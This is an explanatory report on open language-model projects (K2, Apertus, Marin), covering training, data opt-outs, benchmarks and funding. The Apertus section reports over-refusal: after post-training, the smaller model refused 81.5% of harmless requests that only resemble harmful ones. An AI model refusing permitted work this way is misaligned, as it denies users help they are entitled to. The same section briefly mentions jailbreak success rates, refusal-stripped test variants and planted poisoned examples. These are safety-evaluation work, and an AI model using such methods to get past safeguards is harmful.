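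K2-V2 leads in mathematics partly because its developers taught it to write out long chains of reasoning during midtraining, which many others leave until post-training. Some scores jumped at the start of a training stage and then stayed flat, which the developers attribute to a change in answer style rather than new knowledge. On general knowledge, K2-V2 only matched the much smaller Olmo 3.

The institute made its study of loss spikes more systematic. For each step, it calculated how unusual the loss was compared with recent steps:

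spike score = (loss − recent median loss) ÷ (1.4826 × median distance from that median)

A score above 5 counts as a spike. If the recent median loss is 1.50 and the median distance from it is 0.01, a loss of 1.60 scores about 6.7. The vast majority of K2-V2's spikes came in the first 40% of training. Monitoring software detected long spikes and automatically returned the run to an earlier checkpoint.

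### K2 Think and the claim of sovereignty

K2 Think is the institute's reasoning model, and its two versions have different origins. The institute released the original, with 32 billion parameters, in September 2025. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and Hao, 2025) reports that it matched or beat much larger models in mathematics. The institute had not pretrained the model itself; Storyboard18's *MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a low-cost reasoning model* (2025) reports that it was built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The institute could publish its own post-training code but not Alibaba's pretraining data, so the model was not fully open.

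The second version, from January 2026, has 70 billion parameters and starts from K2-V2. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) describes about 250 steps of reinforcement learning and calls the model "100% sovereign". In tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, the model's hallucination rate was 52%, compared with 89% for K2-V2.

The claim of sovereignty is accurate for the weights but less so for the training data. The institute chose the worked solutions in K2-V2's midtraining data, but many of them came from Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1) and an American one (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b). American companies also designed the processors.

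### K2-Horizon in 2026

In September 2026 the institute released K2-Horizon, a set of six models trained from scratch. The smallest has 0.9 billion parameters and is meant for phones. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. It scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' overall index, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). In the institute's own tests, it ranked first or second among five recent open models on most coding and agent tasks, but lower on expert-level science.

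The weights came out before the data. The day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026) noted in *K2 Horizon* that the promised training text was still missing. The November paper lists 21.6 terabytes of it, along with 380 checkpoints and logs from 58 training runs, but that covers only pretraining. For midtraining and post-training, the institute offers the code that generated the data instead of the data itself. Language models generate much of that data, and their output normally varies between runs, so another group would get similar but not identical text.

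The checkpoints have also become sparser. Four of the models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and each has about 70 public checkpoints, an average of one for every 340 billion tokens. Amber has one for every 3.5 billion. Researchers can therefore determine much less precisely when a model learned something.

In other ways K2-Horizon is better suited to experiments than its predecessors. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models were trained on identical batches at every step, as were the 3.7-billion-parameter model and a 36-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Like the Pythia models, these pairs allow controlled comparisons, but of model design as well as size. The mixture-of-experts model uses fewer than 5 billion parameters per token, yet it came within a few points of the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model on every benchmark.

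The logs also complicate the earlier findings about loss spikes, since only 52% of spikes in the 32-billion-parameter run came in the first 40% of training. *K2-Horizon* suggests that this is because the learning rate stayed at its peak, whereas K2-V2's fell steadily. The 0.9-billion-parameter model fits this explanation, because its learning rate fell and 91% of its spikes came early. But it was also much smaller and was trained on far less text, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

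The largest model was the least stable, and engineers or software returned it to an earlier checkpoint 40 times. Near step 199,555, its loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The software resumed from step 199,500, but the loss spiked again in almost the same place. After ten attempts, going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point. About 1,000 steps later the run got stuck again, and the software restarted it from a single checkpoint more than forty times before a return to step 200,000 solved the problem. Another group training a model of this size could save a lot of computing by going back further the first time a failure repeats.

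### What state support buys and what it risks

State support gives LLM360 computing power that donations could hardly pay for. Pretraining K2-V2 alone would cost more than four times EleutherAI's annual budget. LLM360 has also continued through several generations of models, while BigScience stopped after one and Ai2 has lost many of the people who built Olmo 3.

Public money also pays for the Swiss Apertus models, but LLM360 depends heavily on one university and on a government whose goals are economic growth and prestige. Openness serves those goals as long as it attracts attention and talent. If the institute built a model good enough to sell, or one the government considered strategically valuable, secrecy might serve them better. LLM360 wrote its own standard, and no outside body can make the institute follow it. Existing releases are fairly safe, since most have permissive licences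 and anyone can keep a copy. The openness of future releases is less certain, and LLM360 has already released less of the later training data for K2-Horizon than it did for K2-V2.

A state sponsor may also want to influence a model's output. K2-65B's developers trained its chat version partly on a small set of prompts about Emirati culture, for "region-specific alignment". The published dataset for safety and culture has only 571 of the more than 4 million examples used for fine-tuning. This does not suggest heavy political control, and outsiders can read the examples and judge for themselves. For K2-Horizon, outsiders can inspect the code that generated the post-training data but not the exact examples used in training.

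## The Swiss AI Initiative and the Apertus models

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, run the Swiss AI Initiative with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. The initiative is a continuing programme that uses public supercomputing, whereas BLOOM depended on one grant of time on a French public supercomputer. The initiative's best-known product is Apertus, a family of multilingual models whose name is Latin for "open".

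### Public money and a national supercomputer

The ETH Board, which oversees the federal institutes, is supporting the initiative from 2025 to 2028. The most valuable support is time on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, which uses Nvidia's GH200 chips. Researchers apply for this time in rounds, and the third round for large projects awarded 8.5 million GPU-hours, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*.

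Training Apertus takes a large share of the machine. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) estimates that pretraining the first models used roughly 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, assuming that each processor draws 560 watts. That implies about 9 million GPU-hours, which would cost around $25 million at the October 2026 rental price of the H100, a closely related chip. The second version received another 9 million GPU-hours. Its main pretraining runs used about 2 million of them, and the rest covered post-training, experiments, evaluation and idle time.

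Swisscom, Switzerland's largely state-owned telecoms company, is a "strategic partner", according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*. Swisscom sells businesses access to AI through its own Swiss platform. Neither Apertus technical report lists a Swisscom employee among its contributors, so the company probably does more to distribute the models than to build them.

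In a joint release with the two universities, CSCS (2026) describes the long-term goal as sovereign AI infrastructure, an open alternative to commercial models. Sovereignty means that a Swiss hospital or ministry can run a model on its own computers, keep its documents there, and keep operating if a foreign supplier changes its terms. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, who leads the project with two EPFL professors, says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". The public may have expected it to compete, since Allen's launch report for Swissinfo (2025) was headlined *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*.

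A ministry could get much of this independence by downloading a Chinese or American open-weights model. Training from scratch also means that Swiss institutions know what text went into the model and employ people who can build the next one.

### The recipe for the first models

The initiative released two Apertus models in September 2025, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) trained both on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 GPUs. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training the larger model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly six times as much as the largest Olmo 3 and somewhat more than LLM360's K2-V2.

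About 40% of the text is not in English. It covers 1,811 languages, but mostly in the proportions found on the web, so many of them contribute very little. Post-training covered 149 languages. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has evaluated the model's quality in the least common ones.

Training began with a broad mix of web pages and code. Over five stages, the developers filtered the web text more strictly and added more mathematics. In the last 1.5 trillion tokens, as the learning rate fell, they also added Wikipedia, translated documents and examples of tasks.

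The Apertus models use two unusual components, a new activation function (the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input) and an optimizer that retains information from older updates for longer. To test the whole design, the team trained its own architecture on the exact token sequences from the start of Ai2's Olmo 2 runs, a clean comparison that was possible only because Ai2 had published its data in order. The 1-billion-parameter version reached Olmo 2's loss with 46% fewer tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter version with 30% fewer.

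The final runs had no major loss spikes. Switching to a less precise number format made training 26% faster, but the loss rose sharply after about 300 billion tokens, and the team switched back. The 70-billion-parameter model's learning rate was probably a more damaging mistake. The model improved less than expected at the end of training, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspected that they had set the rate too low. Later experiments supported them, since doubling the rate worked better.

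The release includes weights, intermediate checkpoints, code and public training logs. For most of the data, it provides scripts that rebuild the training text from public datasets hosted elsewhere. That meets the standard for a fully open release as long as the hosts keep the datasets online.

### Applying new opt-outs to old web pages

A website's owner can put a file called robots.txt on the site to tell crawlers which pages not to visit. Many owners added rules against AI crawlers only after chatbots became popular. By then, archives such as Common Crawl held years of their pages. Developers who respect robots.txt usually apply the rules that were in force when the crawler visited.

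The Apertus team applied the newer rules to the older pages:

1. They ranked web domains by how much text each contributed to two large public datasets, and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages.
2. They downloaded each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. They looked for rules that block known AI crawlers.
4. They deleted the blocked content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

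If a newspaper allowed all crawlers in 2016 but blocked AI crawlers in 2024, Apertus's training data excludes its 2016 articles. This filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual tokens.

The method has gaps. The team treated a site as usable if its robots.txt file was unavailable, and did not check sites outside the top million. The filter works by domain, so it also misses articles copied to other sites. The team also assumed that owners who had never heard of robots.txt had no objection. EleutherAI's Common Pile, by contrast, includes only text with an open licence.

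The choice of default matters even more for images. For one large collection of web pages with pictures, Xu and colleagues calculated that keeping only domains whose robots.txt files they had on record would discard about 96% of it. They instead removed only the domains known to object, which discarded about 2%. Some other image datasets record only where a picture is hosted, so the team could not apply opt-outs to them.

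The Swiss AI Initiative has become more cautious in its claims about legal compliance. An earlier version of its website, *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, advertised a model "built to meet EU AI Act requirements" under the heading "Compliant at Scale". The current heading is "Responsible at Scale", and Xu and colleagues do not claim that their practices are legally sufficient.

### The Goldfish objective

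Opt-outs limit what the model reads. A second measure, the Goldfish objective, makes it less likely to repeat what it has read word for word. It changes the loss so that the model is never graded on about one token in 50:

Goldfish loss = sum of the losses on the graded tokens ÷ number of graded tokens

If a training document contains the sentence "The council approved the new bridge after a long debate" and the software leaves "bridge" out of the loss, the model still reads the word and uses it to predict "after". But it gets no penalty for failing to predict "bridge" itself, so training does not push it to memorize that this sentence continues that way. If the losses on five neighbouring tokens are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 2.1 and 0.5, and the software leaves out the fourth, the average falls from 0.7 to 0.35.

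If someone prompts the model with the start of the document, it has to predict the token at each gap. One wrong prediction, such as "school" for "bridge", often makes the rest of the text diverge from the original. A 500-token passage has about ten gaps. If the model predicted each one correctly half the time, it would reproduce the whole passage about once in a thousand attempts.

Popular texts appear on the web many times, so the software has to skip the same tokens in every copy. Otherwise the model could learn a token skipped in one copy from another. The software decides whether to skip a token by applying a fixed formula to the 50 tokens before it. This skips the same tokens in identical passages but may skip different ones in an edited copy, so the protection is weaker for texts that circulate in several versions. It also doesn't stop the model from paraphrasing.

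To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, repeating them between one and 128 times. Goldfish strongly suppressed word-for-word recall even after 128 repetitions. The planted passages are public, as is a small set of poisoned examples that the team added for security research.

### Apertus 1.5 and Apertus Mini

The initiative released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. The developers continued training the original models, the smaller on about 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on about 2 trillion. The new models accept images and audio but reply only in text. They can process 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before, and can write out their reasoning before answering if the user turns that on.

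Xu and colleagues describe the difficulties of working on a shared machine. Another project needed all of Alps for two weeks, so Apertus trained at night and at weekends. The supercomputer's automatic clean-up deleted part of the prepared data, which the team had to regenerate. They discarded the first run of the smaller model partly because the launch scripts had missed much of the English, mathematics and code, which were stored in various people's personal directories. When they downloaded images from millions of URLs, internet providers blacklisted an IP address that other scientists at the centre also used. They stopped training the larger model at half the planned number of tokens to free processors for the next Apertus, which is one reason the larger model is hardly better with images than the smaller one.

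Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses. As those links stop working, other groups will find the image part of the recipe harder to reproduce than the text part.

Anyone can retrain an open model to remove its refusals, so the team made versions of each release candidate without refusals and tested how useful they would be for building weapons, among other harms. Outside evaluators also got access. In one benchmark, the smaller model with its refusals in place complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% of those that used human-written jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' limited ability is the main protection against misuse.

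Apertus Mini, released in June 2026, is for phones and other small devices. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues, 2026) describes new models with about 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, made by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The researchers ran the original 8-billion-parameter Apertus over 1.7 trillion tokens and stored the 256 most likely next tokens at each position, with their probabilities. The small models learned mainly to match those probabilities, which contain more information than the single token that came next in the text.

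The developers could reuse the stored probabilities for all three sizes. Producing these probabilities and training the three models took about 12% of the computation used to pretrain the 8-billion-parameter model. On a set of general tests, the largest of the three base models averaged 61.5, against 65.0 for the model it imitated. The team then stored the numbers in some models less precisely to save memory. CSCS counts 16 models in the Mini suite, while Panferov and colleagues count 24 new checkpoints in total.

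### Four million downloads and mixed results

Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, as Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reaches that many in under two months. Downloads are a poor measure of use, however, because one organization's software may download the same files many times.

The canton of Ticino runs a version of Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their position. EPFL researchers used it as one of the base models for MeditronFO, an open framework for medical models. Current AI, an international partnership for public-interest AI, built an experimental chatbot on Apertus. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added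 Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) describes this integration as the researchers' first source of direct feedback from real-world use.

Users were also disappointed with the first version, complaining mostly that its answers broke down in long conversations, especially when they switched languages. The developers had not measured this in their benchmarks, so they added an automatic check for repetitive text. Ibrahim (2025) reported in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that Apertus had the same biases as large commercial systems. Publishing the training data does not remove a bias, but it lets people look for the source.

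The developers' own tests show how far version 1.5 has improved and how far it still trails. These scores are for the larger models with written-out reasoning turned off:

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 89.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 74.9 |
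| HumanEval (programming) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 96.2 |
| Global-MMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 83.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA (knowledge of Switzerland) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.3 |

Apertus 1.5 performs worse than the much smaller Olmo 3.1 in general knowledge, mathematics and programming. It also performs worse than Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on knowledge of Switzerland, which is more awkward for a national model.

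Apertus does much better in Romansh, a national language with few speakers. Human judges gave the smaller Apertus 1.5 model 77 out of 100 for translating German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh. EuroLLM, a European model with 22 billion parameters, got 3.5, and a small model from the French company Mistral got zero. Commercial developers have little reason to work on a language this small, so these results are probably the best technical argument for a publicly funded model.

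Factual errors remain common. On short questions about real people and things, the larger model gave a false answer 60% of the time, compared with 54% for its predecessor. The smaller model stayed at about 72%, although it became much better at declining to describe invented things. Both models also refuse too often. On a set of requests that resemble harmful ones but are meant to be harmless, post-training raised the smaller model's refusal rate from 3.6% to 81.5%. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, but too few to explain the rise.

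### Whether compliance cost performance

These scores might suggest that respecting opt-outs makes a model worse. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), a study connected with the project, tests the idea directly by measuring what it calls the data compliance gap:

gap = score of a model trained on all the text − score of one trained only on text whose owners have not opted out

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* finds no significant performance gap between models trained with and without text whose owners opted out, at the model sizes an academic budget allowed. It leaves open whether a gap would appear in larger models or if many more owners opted out. Nobody has tested the effect at 70 billion parameters by training a second Apertus on unfiltered text.

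The history of Apertus also suggests that compliance was not the main problem. Version 1.5 kept the same rules, yet its larger model nearly doubled its mathematics score and gained 24 points in programming. These gains came from better data, a higher learning rate and new post-training methods. The filter removed less than a tenth of the text, and Goldfish skipped only 2% of tokens. The remaining gap to Olmo 3.1 could easily come from Ai2's more extensive midtraining and post-training.

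As with Olmo 3, however, part of the improvement came from text that other models generated. The worked reasoning in Apertus 1.5's post-training data includes output from Google's Gemma and from Chinese models such as Qwen and Kimi. If the developers of those models ignored opt-outs, Apertus has benefited indirectly from text that its own developers would have excluded. Training on other models' output may also explain why Apertus 1.5's responses sometimes name another company as its developer, particularly in less common languages. The evidence therefore suggests only that respecting opt-outs does little harm to a model's performance at today's opt-out rates, at least when its developer can still use output from models that may not have respected them.

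### OpenEuroLLM, a larger consortium

OpenEuroLLM, a project with similar aims, began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, more than half of it from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. It is separate from the EuroLLM models in the Apertus tests. Its 20 partners include universities, companies, and supercomputing centres in Spain, Italy, Finland, and the Netherlands. Its first releases included reference models of about 2 billion parameters, each for a single language.

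The two budgets are hard to compare because the main cost of Apertus is processor time, which never appears as a cash grant. The Swiss project has a simpler structure, in which two universities lead the work and one centre provides the computing. It released a major update less than eleven months after its first release. Public AI, which hosts Apertus for international users, promises Apertus 2 in "months, not years" in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

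## Marin, a model project developed in public

Marin publishes its work from the moment someone proposes an experiment, whereas most of the projects described so far publish a recipe once the model is finished, although BigScience showed BLOOM's loss curve during training. David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024, and it released its first model, with 8 billion parameters, in May 2025. In November 2026 it finished pretraining a model with 535 billion parameters, more than any other model from these six projects.

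*Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes the project as an "open lab", meant to share the whole process behind a model, including its experiments and training logs. Anyone can therefore read Marin's plans before there are results, and failures stay on record.

### From a proposal to a recorded result

Each Marin experiment has an issue, a public page on the code-sharing site GitHub where people describe and discuss the idea. Developers submit new code as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before adding it to the shared program. While a model trains, the software posts the model's loss and other measurements to a public page on the tracking service Weights & Biases. Marin keeps a record of every step from raw data to final model, including failed experiments.

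Marin publicly documented its work with Muon, an optimizer, which is the part of the training software that calculates how to change each parameter after a batch of text. Pull request 1405 covers small runs that used Muon to train models with Meta's Llama design. Calvin Xu's *Qwen 3 speedruns (QK Norm, Muon)* links to that pull request and shows the loss curves for four more models, which have 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and used matching settings but a different design.

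Issue 1380 covers a riskier test, in which the team tried to rescue an unstable 32-billion-parameter run by switching to Muon partway through. The loss looked better at first and then spiked, slightly later than it had with the old optimizer. The team let the run continue but abandoned it when the loss began climbing steadily. Marin adds in its retrospective that Muon probably needed more tuning, so the test showed only that a quick switch would not save this model.

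That caution was justified, because the 535-billion-parameter model uses a version of Muon for most of its weights. The team had tried Muon on the 32-billion-parameter model, which a reader could not tell from the finished model alone. Someone who saw only the loss curve from that failed attempt might have dismissed Muon too soon.

Marin's training software, Levanter, also makes its runs easier to check. It can retrieve any batch of training text, as EleutherAI's tool does for Pythia. Kilaru and Hall report that the first model's training stayed bit-for-bit reproducible after interruptions. However, that model's permanent checkpoints are much further apart than those of LLM360's Amber. The team saved one every 20,000 steps, or every 84 billion tokens early in the run and every 336 billion near the end.

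### Changing the recipe of the 8B model during training

Google supplied the processors through the TPU Research Cloud, which had also supported EleutherAI. The team chose a model of about 8 billion parameters because that was the largest it could train for long enough on the 512 TPU chips it had reserved. The team copied the design of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and started training without a complete plan, expecting to add better data and methods along the way. Staff called this the "Tootsie Roll" process, after a sweet whose makers mix some of each day's batch into the next.

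| Phase | Tokens (trillions) | Main data | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 0 to 2.7 | DCLM, a filtered web dataset, with some code and mathematics | First run on 512 TPUs |
| Ocelot | 2.7 to 3.78 | Same | Larger TPU cluster and batches three times the size |
| Jellyfish | 3.78 to 4.78 | About 70% web text and code, 30% papers, mathematics and reference text | Learning rate fell to a tenth |
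| Phoenix | 4.78 to 11.1 | Nemotron-CC, a web dataset from Nvidia, with some code | Learning rate went back up |
| Starling | 11.1 to 12.75 | 70% Nemotron-CC, 30% higher-quality sources | Learning rate fell to a hundredth |

The team improvised these phases. They began Jellyfish because the DCLM data was running low, and Phoenix because the processors were available for longer than expected. They expected the loss to jump sharply when they raised the learning rate and changed datasets, but it soon settled slightly below its earlier level.

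Before lowering the learning rate, the Marin team tested which sources to add, using short trials like those Ai2 ran for midtraining. Replacing 30% of the web text with sources such as Wikipedia and research papers made the model better at predicting similar text but worse at benchmark tasks. The team suggests that this is because web text contains more quizzes and other question-and-answer material, which teaches a model to follow examples. The best mix was 70% ordinary text, 15% high-quality text and 15% FLAN, a collection of tasks with answers. A mix with 30% FLAN and no high-quality text did worse than ordinary text alone.

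When the team lowered the learning rate further than in Jellyfish, the training loss slowly rose. Resetting the optimizer did not help, nor did removing weight decay, a standard method of keeping weights small. Measurements showed that the weights in the output layer, which gives every possible next token a score, were growing out of control. Adding z-loss, a small penalty on large scores, fixed this, and the team has used it by default since.

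The retrospective also describes mistakes. The team trained the model for 2.7 trillion tokens with a Llama 2 setting it had meant to replace, and an error made one of its monitoring methods useless for a while. The finished model still beat Llama 3.1 8B on 14 of 19 tests and tied on two, with an average of 66.6 against 65.3. Questions from many of these tests appear in public training datasets, and the Marin team warns that this affects the comparison. Pretraining took about 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula.

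### The 32B model and its unstable loss

The next model, with 32 billion parameters, began training in June 2025, when many students were leaving for the summer. One full-time research engineer remained, with occasional guidance from a few PhD students. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one person kept the run going on most days while mainly working on other things.

The run started on four groups of interruptible TPUs, which Google could reclaim when it needed them. As spare chips became scarce, the team had to continue with three groups and reduced the batch from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 so that the work would divide evenly. At step 21,010 of 192,000, about 11% of the way through, the run moved to a reserved cluster and stayed there.

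Google's blog post praises the TPUs as completely reliable. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that one employee was not enough to look after a large run on makeshift infrastructure and interruptible chips. Both accounts can be true, since the hardware may work perfectly and still leave one person with too much to do.

The loss spiked more often than it had in the smaller model. Some people who followed the run online thought it was doomed, while others thought the spikes were acceptable because the model recovered quickly. The team tried several remedies:

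- At about step 56,400, it lowered the cap on the gradient's size from 1.0 to 0.2.
- At about step 72,200, it began limiting parameter updates that were much larger than recent ones.
- On a tip from Luca Soldaini, one of Olmo's developers, it began skipping suspicious updates altogether.

These measures made the spikes milder but did not stop them, and by step 80,000 they were unavoidable. The team rebuilt the optimizer's record of past updates, a procedure it called "necromancy", which helped for a few thousand steps. It then tried to switch to Muon, but the switch failed.

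The team fixed the loss spikes by changing the model itself. In attention, the model multiplies a list of numbers called a query by another called a key to determine how much one token should influence another. If these numbers grow too large, the results become extreme, and small changes to the weights can have large effects. QK-Norm rescales each query and key before they are multiplied. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Llama but includes this step, so the team copied Marin's weights from step 80,000 into a Qwen3-style model and continued training. The loss jumped at first, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and never spiked in the same way again.

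The staff had considered QK-Norm at the outset but left it out because their 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had been stable without it. Marin's retrospective attributes the omission to overconfidence. The repair took little extra compute because it preserved the training already done on 2.7 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues' records of damaged K2-65B checkpoints show what happens when such a run goes wrong. Marin's record also shows which of the attempted repairs failed and which one worked.

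### Leaked test questions and a poor shuffle

The first attempt at the final stage, called Bison, produced a strong model that scored strangely low on the GSM8K mathematics test. The cause was a file of GSM8K test questions in Dolmino, the data Ai2 had assembled for Olmo 2's midtraining. Marin had already changed its code to exclude the file, but the cluster was still using an older stored copy.

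Training on the answers lowered the score because the leaked copies were in a different format. The benchmark software puts small calculations in special brackets, but the model had learned versions of the same questions without them, so it assigned the brackets a very low probability. Ai2 saw a similar effect with leaked GSM8K questions while developing Olmo 3. An open dataset can pass its errors on to other projects, but openness also let Marin find the source of this one.

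The second fault concerned the order of the training text. To avoid storing a huge list of shuffled positions, the software calculated each one with a formula:

position = (a × x + b) mod N

Here *x* counts the items drawn so far, *N* is the number of items, and *a* and *b* are fixed whole numbers. "Mod N" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. With *N* = 10, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the software reads items 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7, 0, 3, 6 and 9. It reads each item exactly once as long as *a* and *N* have no common factor. But if *a* is small compared with *N*, it reads nearby items one after another, and these often come from the same source.

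Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted and stayed at its new level, but the loss on separate test text did not change. This suggested that the model was fine and the training text had changed. The team switched to a Feistel shuffle, which splits the binary digits of each position into two halves and scrambles them repeatedly. Like the previous shuffle, it uses every item once without a stored list, but it mixes the items far better.

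The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the final stage with the new shuffle and cleaner mathematics data. This attempt, called Mantis, became the released model:

| Model | Average of 19 tests | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 32B, discarded Bison version | 63.0 | 54.7 | 10.4 | 29.3 |
| Marin 32B, released Mantis version | 65.2 | 69.1 | 15.3 | 42.7 |
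| Olmo 2 32B | 63.2 | 76.4 | 12.7 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 65.1 | 82.0 | 25.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (Alibaba) | 68.1 | 89.3 | 36.3 | 48.8 |

The shuffle may not account for all of the improvement, because the team replaced the mathematics data at the same time and later added Python code. Repeating the stage also meant discarding a version that had used 1.07 trillion tokens and about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixth of the compute used to train the released model.

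The released model was the strongest fully open base model of its size for about a month, until Olmo 3 overtook it in mathematics and code. Marin warns that the model has had no safety training or safety evaluation.

### Delphi and forecasts published before training

Much of the trouble with the 32-billion-parameter model came from guessing its settings. In its next project, Delphi, Marin tried to make large training runs predictable from small ones. Delphi is partly modelled on Pythia and consists of a rule for choosing a model's settings, a set of models trained with those settings, and an equation that predicts the loss of larger models.

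The developers trained models on fixed computing budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upward. At each budget, a larger model has to read less text. With 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, for example, they could train a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 7 billion tokens or, by the usual formula, a 1.6-billion-parameter model on about 31 billion. Comparing several such models shows which size makes the best use of the budget. The developers then fitted a curve to the results. Scaling laws, as such curves are known, usually have this form:

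loss = E + A × C^(−α)

*C* is the computation in FLOP, and *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation. *A* and α describe how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as computation increases. Suppose *E* is 1.70, α is 0.15, and a small model has a loss of 2.70. With 300 times as much computation, the part above 1.70 shrinks from 1.00 to about 0.43, so the predicted loss is about 2.13.

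Delphi's largest run used 10²³ FLOP to train a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. Before it began, the developers published a forecast of its final loss based on runs that used at most a three-hundredth of the computation, and the actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, according to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the documentation for one of the small models. In the example above, an error of 0.2% would equal misjudging the computation by about 7%, and an error of 1% would equal misjudging it by about 40%.

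Delphi also predicts benchmark scores, since loss is not the same as usefulness. It first predicts how much probability a model will give to correct answers, then uses data on many other models to convert that into the share of questions the model will get right. Like Ai2's data-mixing experiments, this avoids relying on the accuracy of small models, which stays close to chance on hard tests below about 10²¹ FLOP.

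Delphi also includes the repeated runs with different random seeds that Pythia lacks, though only for some of its larger models. The models were trained mostly on English web text. The rule is meant to find the best model for a given training budget, but developers who expect heavy use often prefer to train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run.

A laboratory that publishes a forecast in advance also cannot quietly drop a prediction that fails. Marin published another forecast in spring 2026, for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports a forecast loss of 2.252, and the model finished slightly below it. Hall estimates that the model's recipe theoretically needs 6.7 times less computation than Delphi's, but the actual speedup on Google's older TPUs was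 only 3.6-fold.

### Open Athena and the new sources of computing

By mid-2025, Hall felt Marin had gone as far as it could with one full-time employee and borrowed computers. Jeff Hammerbacher, chief executive of the nonprofit Open Athena, offered to take the project in and pay for a larger team without making it less open. Marin accepted and grew to ten full-time employees within about a year.

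Hammerbacher, David Siegel, Mike Abbott and Jared Crooks founded Open Athena in 2024. It provides university laboratories with engineers, computing and project coordination, and the laboratories contribute scientific expertise and data. Besides Marin, it has worked with Cornell on models of plant DNA and with MIT on protein design. In *Meet Our Team*, Bushwick (2026) interviews Gonzalo Benegas, who left academia for Open Athena. He works on MarinDNA, a DNA model built with many of Marin's methods. Benegas says the staff can share results sooner because they do not have to aim for peer-reviewed papers.

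Open Athena now employs every engineer who works full-time on Marin. Liang is still a professor at Stanford, but the university no longer employs the core team.

The computing comes from a different donor, the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, which is the charity of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. It paid for the processors used in the 535-billion-parameter run and is supporting Marin's computing for a year. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls this a "generous gift of compute" but does not give its value. CoreWeave, which also supplied EleutherAI, hosts the Nvidia chips.

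Marin moved from Google's chips to Nvidia's, and in both cases the supplier or its chief executive had something to gain. The earlier models publicly demonstrated Google's TPUs and software. Marin has now published its code for Nvidia's hardware, which may help other laboratories use the same chips. Marin is less dependent on either company because it can run on both, but it still relies on donations for any large run.

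### The 535B run

The new mixture-of-experts model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. A small component called a router sends each token to 8 of 384 specialized sections, or experts, in each layer, and two more experts process every token.

Dial (2026) explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that a deadline shaped most of the design. The team received 768 GB200 processors on 15 July and wanted the best possible model by December. It allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 for delays. Every week, the staff asked whether another week of making the software faster would be worth the lost training time. With 80 days left, a week of this work is worthwhile only if it makes training about 10% faster for the remaining 73 days.

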